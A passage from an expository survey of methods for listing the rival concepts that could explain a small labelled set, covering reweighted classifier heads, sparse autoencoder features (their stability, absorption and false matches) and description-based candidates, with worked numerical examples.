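Another approach is to keep many heads and let new labels decide which ones matter. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, train 100 heads on one network without any penalty for agreement. Each head adds its output to that of a small random network that training leaves unchanged, which helps to keep the heads different. When a few new labels arrive, the program counts each head's errors *L*ₖ on them and gives the head a weight

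*w*ₖ = exp(−*L*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−*L*ⱼ).

A head with no errors therefore has about 2.7 times the weight of a head with one error, and 20 times the weight of a head with three. The prediction is the weighted average over all the heads. This requires no further training, and the 100 heads add only 0.03% to the size of a model with two billion parameters.

The main experiments used reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would prefer them. People want different things from a chatbot, so several interpretations of the same preference data can be valid. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of datasets in which the model picks the better of two answers. Each dataset has its own new labels, and the last column shows accuracy with the best weights, found using the test answers.

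| Size of model | Original model | Equal weights | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| 8 billion | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

For the smaller model, using one label gave a worse result than the original model, and using five gave about the same result. The last column shows that the heads included better answers than ten labels could identify.

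The heads also had limits. On a dataset that separates helpful from harmless answers, reweighting towards harmlessness raised accuracy on that criterion from 50.9% to 57.7%, while fine-tuning a model for it reached 73.3%. Reweighting gave no improvement over equal weights on four datasets of reviews, online comments, satellite images and camera-trap photographs. Lee and colleagues suspect that no weighting of the heads could produce the behaviour these tasks required. The method does not explicitly require the heads to differ in meaning, and random differences between them do little to ensure that they cover the behaviour a task needs.

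### Heads have no names

All of these methods produce lists of numbers. A user can choose between heads without having names for them, by labelling a picture the heads disagree on. Aligned AI points out that this label is more informative than a label for an unusual picture, because it also gives information about what all the earlier labels meant. But the user still doesn't know what the rejected alternative was, or exactly what they have accepted.

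Visualisation can help a person choose between heads when the concepts are in different parts of the image. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that influence an answer, on images of a digit joined to a car or truck. It highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other, so a person could have chosen between them without labelling anything new. Highlighting wouldn't distinguish "tank" from "bright" if both depended on the same pixels.

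Otherwise, a person has to work out a head's meaning from the inputs on which it differs from the others, as Aligned AI did with its two most extreme pictures. Suppose one head labels ten dark tanks "yes" and ten bright forests "no", while another does the opposite. The first head could equally be detecting tanks, vehicles, metal or anything made by people. These pictures and the head's labels form another small labelled set, which can be ambiguous in the same way as the original.

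## Sparse autoencoder features as readable candidates

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the continuous range of linear heads with a finite dictionary of features, and a person or a language model can usually name each one. The forum post *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* compares the features to tags attached to each text. With good features, a program could compare every tag with the labels and return the words "tank" and "bright", whereas a linear head gives only a list of 768 numbers.

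### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate layer. In an SAE this layer usually has more entries than the embedding, but only a few can be non-zero for any one input. The idea is that each picture involves only a few of the many concepts found in a large collection.

The encoder multiplies the embedding φ(*x*) by a matrix to get a score for every feature. A sparsity rule then sets most of the scores to zero, which leaves the sparse code *z*. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's own direction in embedding space and adds up the results. In the common "TopK" version, the two formulas are

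*z* = ReLU(TopK(*W*(φ(*x*) − *b*₁) + *b*₂))
φ̂(*x*) = *Vz* + *b*₃.

TopK keeps the *K* largest scores, ReLU sets any negative ones to zero, and the columns of *V* are the features' directions. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets *b* to make the reconstruction φ̂(*x*) as close as possible to φ(*x*). An older version has no TopK step and instead adds a penalty on the size of the code:

loss = ‖φ(*x*) − φ̂(*x*)‖² + λ Σ |*z*ⱼ|.

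A larger λ produces more zeros.

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0) for "vehicle", (0, 1) for "bright" and (0.6, 0.8) for "desert". The embedding (3, 4) equals 3 × "vehicle" plus 4 × "bright", and it also equals 5 × "desert". Both reconstructions are exact, but the first has a penalty of 7λ and the second has a penalty of 5λ. With *K* = 1, only the second is allowed because the first uses two features.

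An SAE learns its dictionary without labels, so it can train on any number of unlabelled inputs before anyone supplies a labelled set. The labels therefore can't influence which features the dictionary contains.

The features start out as unnamed numbers. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, a single entry of *z*, from a concept, a quality that people can describe in words. To match a feature to a concept, a program shows a language model inputs that activate the feature strongly and inputs that activate it weakly, and asks what the strongly activating inputs have in common. The program can then check the answer by having a language model mark which of a further set of inputs contain the concept, and measuring how well those marks agree with the feature's activations.

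### Explaining the labels and explaining a classifier

The same features can help find which concepts could explain a set of labels and which concept a trained classifier relies on. To explain the labels, a program computes the features on the labelled inputs and looks for those that match the labels. To explain a classifier, it decomposes the classifier's own internal activations into features and ablates them one at a time, setting each to zero and running the rest of the classifier to see whether the output changes.

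The two procedures give different results on the tank pictures. Suppose the features "tank" and "bright" are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and a trained classifier scores each picture as 2 × "bright" − 1, with a positive score meaning yes. A bright tank then scores +1.

| Feature | On labelled tanks | On labelled forests | Score of a bright tank after ablating the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
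| "Tank" | always active | never active | +1 |
| "Bright" | always active | never active | −1 |

Both features match the labels perfectly, so both are candidate concepts. But only ablating "bright" changes the classifier's output, because the classifier ignores tanks. Examining only the classifier would therefore show that it detects brightness, but not that "tank" also fits the labels. Finding both candidates, and so judging whether a labelled set is ambiguous, requires an explanation of the labels, although that explanation alone wouldn't show that the classifier had learned the wrong concept.

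### Finding concepts that predict a label

The best-developed method for explaining labels is HypotheSAEs, from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). It was designed for social science and looks for concepts in texts that predict a target, such as how many people click on a headline. It trains an SAE on embeddings of the texts, selects the features that predict the target, and asks a language model to describe each one.

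The program selects features with the lasso, a regression with the same penalty on absolute weights that Kirichenko and colleagues used for their heads. It adjusts the strength of the penalty until the desired number of features remains. To name a feature, GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate it strongly with ten that activate it weakly. GPT-4o proposes several descriptions, and the program keeps the one that best separates 100 strong examples from 100 weak ones.

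A feature can predict the target well while its description predicts it badly, so Movva and colleagues prove a bound on the loss. Let the separation of a feature be the difference between the target's average when the feature is active and its average when it isn't, with the target scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Define the separation of a description in the same way. The two can differ by at most

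(1 − min{precision, recall}) / min{share of texts without the concept, share of texts without the feature}.

Precision is how often the feature is active when the concept is present, and recall is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Suppose a feature has a separation of 0.20, and both the feature and the concept are absent from 95% of texts. If precision and recall are both 90%, the bound is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, so the description's separation is at least 0.20 − 0.105 = 0.095. If both are 75%, the bound is 0.26, which is larger than 0.20, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Many of the separations for headlines were between 0.1 and 0.2, so a description has to be very accurate for the theorem to be useful.

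The method therefore also tests the descriptions directly. GPT-4o-mini reads texts set aside at the start and marks which ones match each description. A regression on these marks shows which descriptions still predict the target when all 20 are included. Movva and colleagues did this for clicks on headlines (8,800 training examples), the party of speakers in the US Congress (114,000) and the star ratings of restaurant reviews (200,000). The table gives the number of statistically significant descriptions out of 20 for each dataset.

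| Method | Headlines | Speeches | Reviews | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam: names the units of a network trained to predict the target | 5 | 8 | 11 | 24 |
| BERTopic: groups texts by topic | 1 | 10 | 12 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC: asks a language model for hypotheses | 3 | 5 | 12 | 20 |

HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29 on the speeches, while HypoGeniC took almost ten hours and cost $11.02 on only 20,000 of them. Its descriptions were also more specific than the output of older methods that count phrases. An earlier study had linked the phrase "oil companies" to Democratic speakers, and HypotheSAEs produced the description "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

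These descriptions are not yet candidate concepts for a small labelled set. A candidate has to fit nearly all the labels, whereas each headline description captures only a weak tendency. None did much better than chance when used alone to pick out the headline with more clicks. For the reviews, HypoGeniC's most predictive descriptions were of the type "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which Movva and colleagues discount because they restate the rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and rude staff. A social scientist learns more from these, but if a user had sorted a few reviews into satisfied and dissatisfied customers, the restatement would be the intended concept.

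Another of their experiments is closer to finding an intended concept, because the right answers were known. They labelled a Wikipedia article "yes" if it belonged to any of five topics, then checked whether HypotheSAEs could recover the topics from about 8,000 labelled articles. It recovered two exactly. The other three descriptions were too narrow or too broad, such as roads in New York State when the topic was roads in the whole Northeast, or historical battles when the topic was battles since 1800. BERTopic missed the battles altogether, and two or three of the five descriptions from each of the other methods were unrelated to any of the topics. The result is encouraging, but even with thousands of labels, HypotheSAEs recovered most of the intended concepts only approximately.

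### Selecting rivals instead of predictors

The lasso is a poor way to list rival explanations of the same labels because it selects features that improve the prediction. Once it has selected one explanation, a rival that makes the same predictions on every labelled example adds nothing. If "tank" and "bright" have identical activations on the labelled pictures, the lasso can divide the weight between them in any proportion without changing the loss. If "bright" has larger activations, it needs less weight to make the same predictions, so the lasso drops "tank". The final regression has the same problem if the held-out pictures show the same correlation, because it can't separate the effects of two concepts that always occur together.

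*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that the selection step of HypotheSAEs works with any statistical model, and uses this to control for variables the researcher already knows about. With the tank pictures, though, controlling for brightness would leave nothing to explain, because brightness already predicts every label. A program looking for rivals should instead compare each feature with the labels separately and keep all those that match.

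Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, also tests features separately, but for a different purpose. The method helps economists discover, for example, which ideas come up more often in survey answers from people who were given some information than from people who were not. A ready-made SAE for a language model marks which of roughly 10,000 concepts appear in each answer. The method then runs one test per concept, with a correction that limits the risk of several false discoveries. Because the SAE already exists, the method can work with several hundred texts, far fewer than HypotheSAEs used. That is still many times more than 20, and the guarantee on false discoveries holds only for large samples.

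There are 184,756 ways to label ten of 20 pictures "yes". If someone chose the ten at random, any given feature would match the choice with a probability of at most 1 in 184,756, so the chance that at least one of 10,000 features matched would be at most about 5%. Unlike a perfectly fitting head, a single feature that fits all 20 labels is therefore real evidence of a pattern. This advantage disappears quickly with fewer labels. If five of ten pictures are labelled "yes", there are only 252 possible choices, and up to 40 of the 10,000 features could be expected to match by chance.

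The names also have to come from a wider collection than the labelled set. Carlson warns that ready-made feature descriptions usually work poorly on a new kind of data, and writes new ones from the researcher's own texts. This would not work for the tank pictures, because the "tank" and "bright" features are active on the same pictures. A language model would be shown bright tanks both times and might well give both features the same name. To distinguish them, it would also need pictures of dark tanks and of bright scenes without tanks.

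### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs have done badly in some large tests, and Peng and colleagues wrote their paper partly to explain why. In one study they describe, Kantamneni and co-authors trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the language model's activations directly, even with few labels, unbalanced classes or mislabelled examples. In another, Wu and co-authors looked for 500 concepts in texts, and four simpler methods detected them better than the SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than the SAE for making a model write about a chosen concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

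Peng and colleagues argue that all of these tasks start from a known concept. Someone looking for basketball players can train a detector for them, and an SAE can only lose information, because its features describe a reconstruction of the original activations. SAEs are more useful when the user can't say in advance which concept they need. This can be a familiar concept such as surprise, which a researcher may not know predicts clicks until a program finds the link. Peng and colleagues add that unreliable features do less harm in this role, because once a feature has suggested a concept, people or language models can check the texts for that concept directly, without the feature.

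This argument fits the proposal to list candidates well, since the user who supplied the tank pictures hasn't thought of brightness. But checking the texts can only expose a bad suggestion, not a missing one, so a concept that the SAE lacks will never come up. The results with few labels are also some evidence against the argument, even though the concepts were known. If the features were much closer to human concepts than other directions in embedding space are, a classifier built on them should need fewer labels, and it apparently did not. Kantamneni's tests don't settle the matter, though, because they measured how accurately a classifier detects one concept, not whether the features include its rivals. The main positive evidence is also not independent, as Peng and Movva led the work on HypotheSAEs as well.

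### Removing a concept from a classifier

The strongest evidence that readable features can help with a complete spurious correlation comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). They trained a linear classifier head on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels could equally have meant "professor or nurse" or "man or woman". On a balanced test set, the head's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%.

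Their method, SHIFT, looks for the features that influenced the head's answers. The effect of a feature *a* on an input *x* is

effect = *m*(*x* with *a* set to 0) − *m*(*x*),

where *m* measures how badly the classifier does on the correct label. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients, which show how fast *m* changes as each feature changes. This produced a list of 67 influential features. The researchers then looked at texts from a large general collection that activated each feature most, and judged that 55 of the features had nothing to do with the task. Many of the 55 concerned language associated with women. They set all 55 to zero and, in a further step, continued training on the original confounded biographies.

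| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT nearly matched training on balanced data without using any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. A person supplied the missing information by looking at the features and deciding which were relevant. The researchers tried the same with the model's individual neurons but gave up because they could make sense of almost none of them.

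The further training step helps find rival interpretations of the labels. Once the gender features are removed, a classifier trained further on the same ambiguous labels can only learn something else, which here was profession. In the tank example, removing "bright" and fitting a new head to the same pictures would produce a tank detector. A program could repeat this, removing the concepts it had already found and asking the user about the next one, until the remaining features no longer fitted the labels.

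The experiment leaves some doubt about how well this would work for an ordinary user. Marks and colleagues built the confounded set themselves, so they already knew that gender was the rival concept when they judged the features. Their list also had 67 entries for what a person would describe as two concepts, so a program would need to group them before showing them to anyone. The SAEs failed to reconstruct between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activations. The method keeps this remainder in the model, but nobody can read it, so an unwanted concept could survive there.

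### Testing features in vision models

*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of intervention to pictures. Vision transformers, which include many versions of CLIP, divide a picture into patches and compute an activation vector for each one. The method encodes these vectors with an SAE and records the reconstruction error. It then changes the feature of interest, decodes the result and adds the error back, so any difference in the output comes only from the changed feature. Stevens and colleagues report that changing features for a bird's markings altered the predicted species in the expected way. In a task that involved labelling every part of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" and leave the rest of the scene intact.

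They contrast this with Grad-CAM, which highlights regions that might matter but gives no way to test whether they do. SAE features can also separate concepts that occupy the same pixels, because "tank" and "bright" can both be active on one patch and a researcher can suppress either one.

Their comparison of two pretrained models shows how much the dictionary depends on the model behind it. An SAE with 24,576 features, trained on CLIP's activations, had a feature for Brazil. It responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. For DINOv2, a model that learned from images without text, the closest feature they found also responded to pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps. If a user sorted holiday photographs by country, the CLIP dictionary could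 suggest the right concept, while the DINOv2 feature would fit some of the same pictures for an unrelated reason. The comparison relies on inspecting individual features by hand, and a concept missing from an SAE's dictionary may still be present in the model it was trained on.

### Features that go with a classifier's mistakes

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that helps people find the few features worth looking at in a text classifier. Its example is a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science or technology. The SAE turns each activation vector of 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which only eight are active for any one word or word fragment. For each feature, the tool collects the articles that activate it and counts the classifier's correct and incorrect answers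 for each topic. A user can then rank the features by, for example, how often the classifier puts a technology article under business when the feature is active.

These rankings show which features accompany a prediction, not which ones cause it. In a set of bright tanks and dark forests, "tank" and "bright" would have the same counts, even if the classifier used only brightness. The tool is therefore most useful when someone already has labelled examples that break the correlation.

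Kerrigan and colleagues tried SAEfarer with five doctoral students familiar with SAEs, giving each half an hour to explore the news classifier. The students found the rankings helpful, but some features had no clear meaning, and short snippets of text were often not enough to work out what a feature represented. Most also wanted to see all the features active on a given text, and some wanted to find groups of features that tend to be active together.

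## Whether a sparse autoencoder's list is stable and complete

A dictionary of features is a good list only if it contains the concepts people mean and doesn't depend on chance details of training. Experiments with SAEs cast doubt on whether their dictionaries meet either condition, though some of the problems shrink when the dictionary is larger or its sparsity is better chosen.

### Different seeds, different features

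Training an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the pairs' average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if its features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,072 features on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

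An SAE's loss has many local minima, so the features it learns depend on its starting weights. Suppose a dictionary has room for one more feature, and "lighthouse" and "camel" would each reduce the reconstruction error by the same amount. The starting weights then determine which one the dictionary includes.

Many of the unmatched features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted well where the feature would be active. The closest available match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Someone who had sorted legal texts by whether their citations contained these abbreviations could have found the right concept with the first SAE, but probably not with the other.

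A program could pool the dictionaries from several seeds, but the pool grows quickly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a typical dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight, so the pool would contain about 100,000 features found in only one dictionary. Older SAEs that penalize the size of the code were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small SAEs of the older type found that more than 90% of features were shared.

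SAEs trained on vision models have the same problem. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 with four different seeds and found an average similarity of about 0.5 between paired features. They suggest, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts reappear and half are new. The average alone doesn't establish this, since it would also be 0.5 if every feature had a partner with a similarity of 0.5.

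Fel and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the features' directions. An ordinary SAE allows any vector as a direction, but an archetypal SAE allows only weighted averages of real embeddings, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the only embeddings were (1, 0) and (0, 1), every direction would have the form (*a*, 1 − *a*) with *a* between 0 and 1, so (1, −1) would be impossible. A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule. They report that their method is about as stable as classical techniques for learning dictionaries, without losing the SAE's reconstruction accuracy. A stable method can still be incomplete, because it can omit the same concept every time.

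Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the best defence of SAEs in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that embeddings are sums of a few "atomic" features, each with its own direction, and prove that under certain conditions an SAE recovers the most common ones first. A larger SAE should then keep the common features and add rarer ones. To test this, they trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two models that embed whole texts. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. The median overlap for principal components, an older way of finding directions in data, was 1%.

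These comparisons varied the dictionary size and the training data, so they don't directly contradict the results on seeds. The two sets of findings are mostly consistent if only common concepts are stable. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently active features appeared in all nine dictionaries, although some fairly common features had no match. An SAE is therefore more dependable for listing a candidate concept like "bright" than an unusual one that a specialist might have in mind.

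### Dictionaries with the wrong units

A dictionary's features can also differ from the units a person had in mind. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but each picture then activates two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so each picture activates only one. Training favours the nine combined features because it rewards sparsity.

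This can hide ambiguity. Suppose a user labels blue squares "yes" and red circles "no". With the six-feature dictionary, a program finds that "blue" and "square" both fit, and can prompt the user to choose between them. With the nine-feature dictionary, "blue square" is the only feature that is active on every positive example and on no negative one, so the program would report a single candidate and the labels would look unambiguous.

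Leask and colleagues tested whether real SAEs do this by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the feature directions of a first one. The first SAE had 49,152 features and was trained on GPT-2, an early language model. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features including science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The decomposition explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions.

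Smaller SAEs avoid some of these combinations but omit other concepts. Leask and colleagues moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the change in reconstruction error. Adding a feature usually raised the error if it duplicated something the smaller SAE already had, and lowered it if the feature was new. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE reconstructed text with that phrase noticeably worse than other text. They conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits their task. Someone listing what a labelled set might mean can't easily follow this advice, because the right size depends on the concept they are trying to find.

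### Why "starts with S" can miss "short"

As a sparse autoencoder's dictionary grows, a general feature often splits into specific ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". This split is fairly harmless because a person can recognise both halves. They also found a less visible problem, which they call absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to particular inputs that have their own feature.

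A small example shows why training favours absorption. Let **s** and **h** be perpendicular unit vectors, where **s** is the direction for "starts with S" and **h** is the direction for the word "short". If we ignore everything else about the words, the embedding of "snake" is **s** and the embedding of "short" is **s** + **h**. The table compares a dictionary with directions **s** and **h** to one with directions **s** and (**s** + **h**)/√2.

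| Word | Active features with **s** and **h** | Penalty | Active features with **s** and (**s** + **h**)/√2 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | "starts with S" at 1 | λ | "starts with S" at 1 | λ |
| "short" | "starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2λ | "short" at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, but the second has a lower penalty. Its feature for "short" also encodes the first letter, and its "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short", even though the word starts with S.

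Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short", where another feature was active. The "short" feature pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was so strongly active that it contributed about as much in that direction as the main feature normally did. When the researchers ablated the "short" feature, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

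They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. A linear classifier trained on the model's activations identified first letters better than the best single feature from any of these SAEs, so the model contained information that the SAEs did not list cleanly.

If a user labels "snake", "sun" and "short" as positive examples, a program that requires a perfect match will reject the "starts with S" feature. Looking at the texts that activate the feature won't reveal the problem, because they all contain words that start with S.

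Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that a general feature which disappears as dictionaries grow will return in still larger ones, next to its specific versions. They found this pattern for words starting with "a". The relevant feature in a dictionary of 512 responded to 96% of the test words starting with "ab", but the one in a dictionary of 2,048 responded to only 24%, because "ab" had its own feature by then. Recovery of the general concept improved again in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many features per text as the largest ones, which suggests that overly strict sparsity caused much of the splitting. Across hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, average recovery at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 features. These results suggest that training a large SAE can help recover general features, although they don't show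 that every general feature returns.

### Concepts that always occur together

Peng and colleagues also point out that no dictionary, however large, can disentangle two atomic features that always occur together in its training data. Suppose **t** is the direction for "tank" and **b** the direction for "bright", and every picture with one also has the other at the same strength, so the data contain **t** + **b** but never **t** or **b** alone. A single feature with the direction **t** + **b** reconstructs these pictures perfectly and is sparser than two separate features, so it scores better on the training objective. If a program lists that feature as a candidate, a person may well call it "tank" and never learn that it also depends on brightness.

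Whether an SAE learns separate features for two properties depends on how they correlate in its training data, not in the labelled set. A broad training collection probably includes dark tanks and bright forests, so an SAE trained on it can have separate features for "tank" and "bright" even if the user's pictures never separate them. But an SAE trained only on the user's collection, as in HypotheSAEs, could reproduce the correlation it is meant to reveal. This is a strong reason to train the SAE on other data, even though features learned from the user's data may describe that data more precisely.

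Concepts that overlap only partly can also share a feature if the dictionary is small. In one of the 4,096-feature dictionaries, a single feature responded to mathematical transformations, the Transformers films and electrical transformers. The 131,072-feature dictionary had a separate feature for each.

### What each design can detect

The type of SAE also affects which concepts can appear in the dictionary. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) describes an SAE's encoder as a projection. The encoder computes a score for every feature, then replaces the list of scores with the nearest list in a permitted set. For an SAE that uses only ReLU, this set contains every list without negative numbers. TopK also requires that at most *K* of the numbers be non-zero.

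The permitted set determines the region of embedding space in which each feature can be active. A feature can detect exactly one concept only if its region matches the region that the concept occupies. Hindupur and colleagues call this a duality, because one can work out how concepts would have to be arranged for a given SAE to find them, or which SAE design would suit a given arrangement of concepts.

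| Design | Where a feature is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU (a ReLU with a learned threshold) | one side of a flat boundary | linearly separable from other concepts |
| TopK | a set of pyramid-shaped regions | at different angles, all with the same number of dimensions |

A ReLU feature is active when *w* · φ(*x*) + *b* > 0, which is the same condition as for a linear head. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding records brightness from 0 to 10, and a user has picked out pictures of medium brightness (4 to 6). A feature that depends on this coordinate can be active above some threshold or below it, but not only in the middle. "Medium brightness" would need two features, one for "brighter than 4" and one for "brighter than 6", and a rule for combining them, so a program that tests one feature at a time would miss it.

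Only *K* TopK features can be active at once, so their regions can have more complicated shapes. However, they mostly distinguish embeddings by angle, which makes it hard to separate concepts that point the same way and differ only in strength. TopK also allows the same number of active features for every input, while ReLU and JumpReLU can vary the number. This matters because some concepts need more dimensions than others. Researchers have found models that represent truth along a single direction and the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions. A fixed *K* may be too small for a complicated concept and larger than necessary for a simple one.

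Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle curved boundaries and differences in dimension, and report that it finds concepts the standard designs miss. They also acknowledge that nobody has a complete account of how models arrange their concepts. This makes it hard to know in advance which design a given labelled set needs.

### Features that miss examples, and features that match by chance

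Even a feature for the right concept may not respond to every example of it. To measure this, Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) collected, for each feature, 15 snippets of text that activated it and asked a language model to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested scored at least 0.9 on a standard measure of interpretability. Of these, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

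In a blind test, people rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples, so the quality of the new texts did not explain the failures. Only about 6% of the interpretable features had such low sensitivity, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded most of the dictionary, including rare features and those that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs became wider. This could be partly because larger dictionaries add many narrow features, so the common ones don't necessarily get worse.

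Low sensitivity makes it risky to require a perfect match. If a feature has a sensitivity of 90% and misses examples independently, it will respond to all ten positive examples in a labelled set only 35% of the time. Allowing a few mistakes reduces this risk but also lets in features that match by chance. The table assumes 20 labels, half of them "yes", and a dictionary of 16,000 features. The third column treats each feature's responses as coin tosses unrelated to the labels.

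| Mistakes allowed | Chance of keeping the right feature | Random features that also qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 74% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 93% | 3 |
| 3 | 99% | 21 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 95 |

A single random feature matches all 20 labels with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Allowing three mistakes makes the right feature nearly certain to stay on the list, but adds about 21 false candidates.

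Most SAE features are active on only a small share of inputs, so the coin-toss calculation overstates the problem when the labels are evenly divided, but it can understate the problem when they are uneven. If only three of the 20 labels are "yes", a feature that is inactive on every input makes three mistakes, and most of the dictionary may qualify. A program should therefore count missed positives separately from false alarms.

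If "starts with L" has split into two features, a program can recover it by checking whether either one is active. But testing pairs also makes chance matches more common, because 16,000 features form about 128 million pairs. If each feature were independently active at random half the time, about seven of those pairs would match all 20 labels in a set split evenly between yes and no. Repairing splits this way can therefore add false candidates faster than true ones.

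Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a statistical method called knockoffs to limit such false discoveries. For every feature, a program creates an artificial copy with the same pattern of correlations with the other features, but without using the labels. It then fits a regression to the labels with the originals and copies together. Each feature *j* receives the score

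*W*ⱼ = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|.

For a feature with nothing to add, the original and the copy are equally likely to get the larger weight, so positive and negative scores are equally likely. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The program selects every feature with a score of at least *t*, where *t* is the lowest threshold that satisfies

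(1 + number of scores at or below −*t*) / (number of scores at or above *t*) ≤ *q*.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features of a small language model's SAE on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With *q*, the target share of false discoveries among the selected features, set at 10%, the method selected 129 features. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but a useful feature can fail the test because another feature provides the same information. The guarantee on false discoveries also assumes that the features roughly follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful for activations that are mostly zero.

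The method would be hard to use with 20 labels. Enkhbayar's version needs more examples than features to estimate the correlations. Unlabelled inputs could help, because creating the copies doesn't require labels. But the threshold also sets a minimum length for the list. Even if no score is negative, the top of the fraction is 1, so at least ten features have to qualify for the fraction to fall to 10%. The method could never return just "tank" and "bright" at that target. To allow a list of two, *q* would have to be 50%, and the guarantee would then permit half of the selected features, on average, to be false.

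## Candidate concepts described in words

Description-based methods write candidate concepts in words after seeing the labelled examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features are fixed before anyone supplies labels and are named afterwards. One model takes the labelled examples and writes descriptions that might separate the positive ones from the negative ones, such as "contains a tank" or "taken in sunshine". A second model then scores each description on every example. The descriptions are the candidate concepts, so a user can read them straight away. In principle, the candidates include anything the first model can write, but a program can test only the descriptions that the model actually writes for these examples.

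### Proposing and scoring

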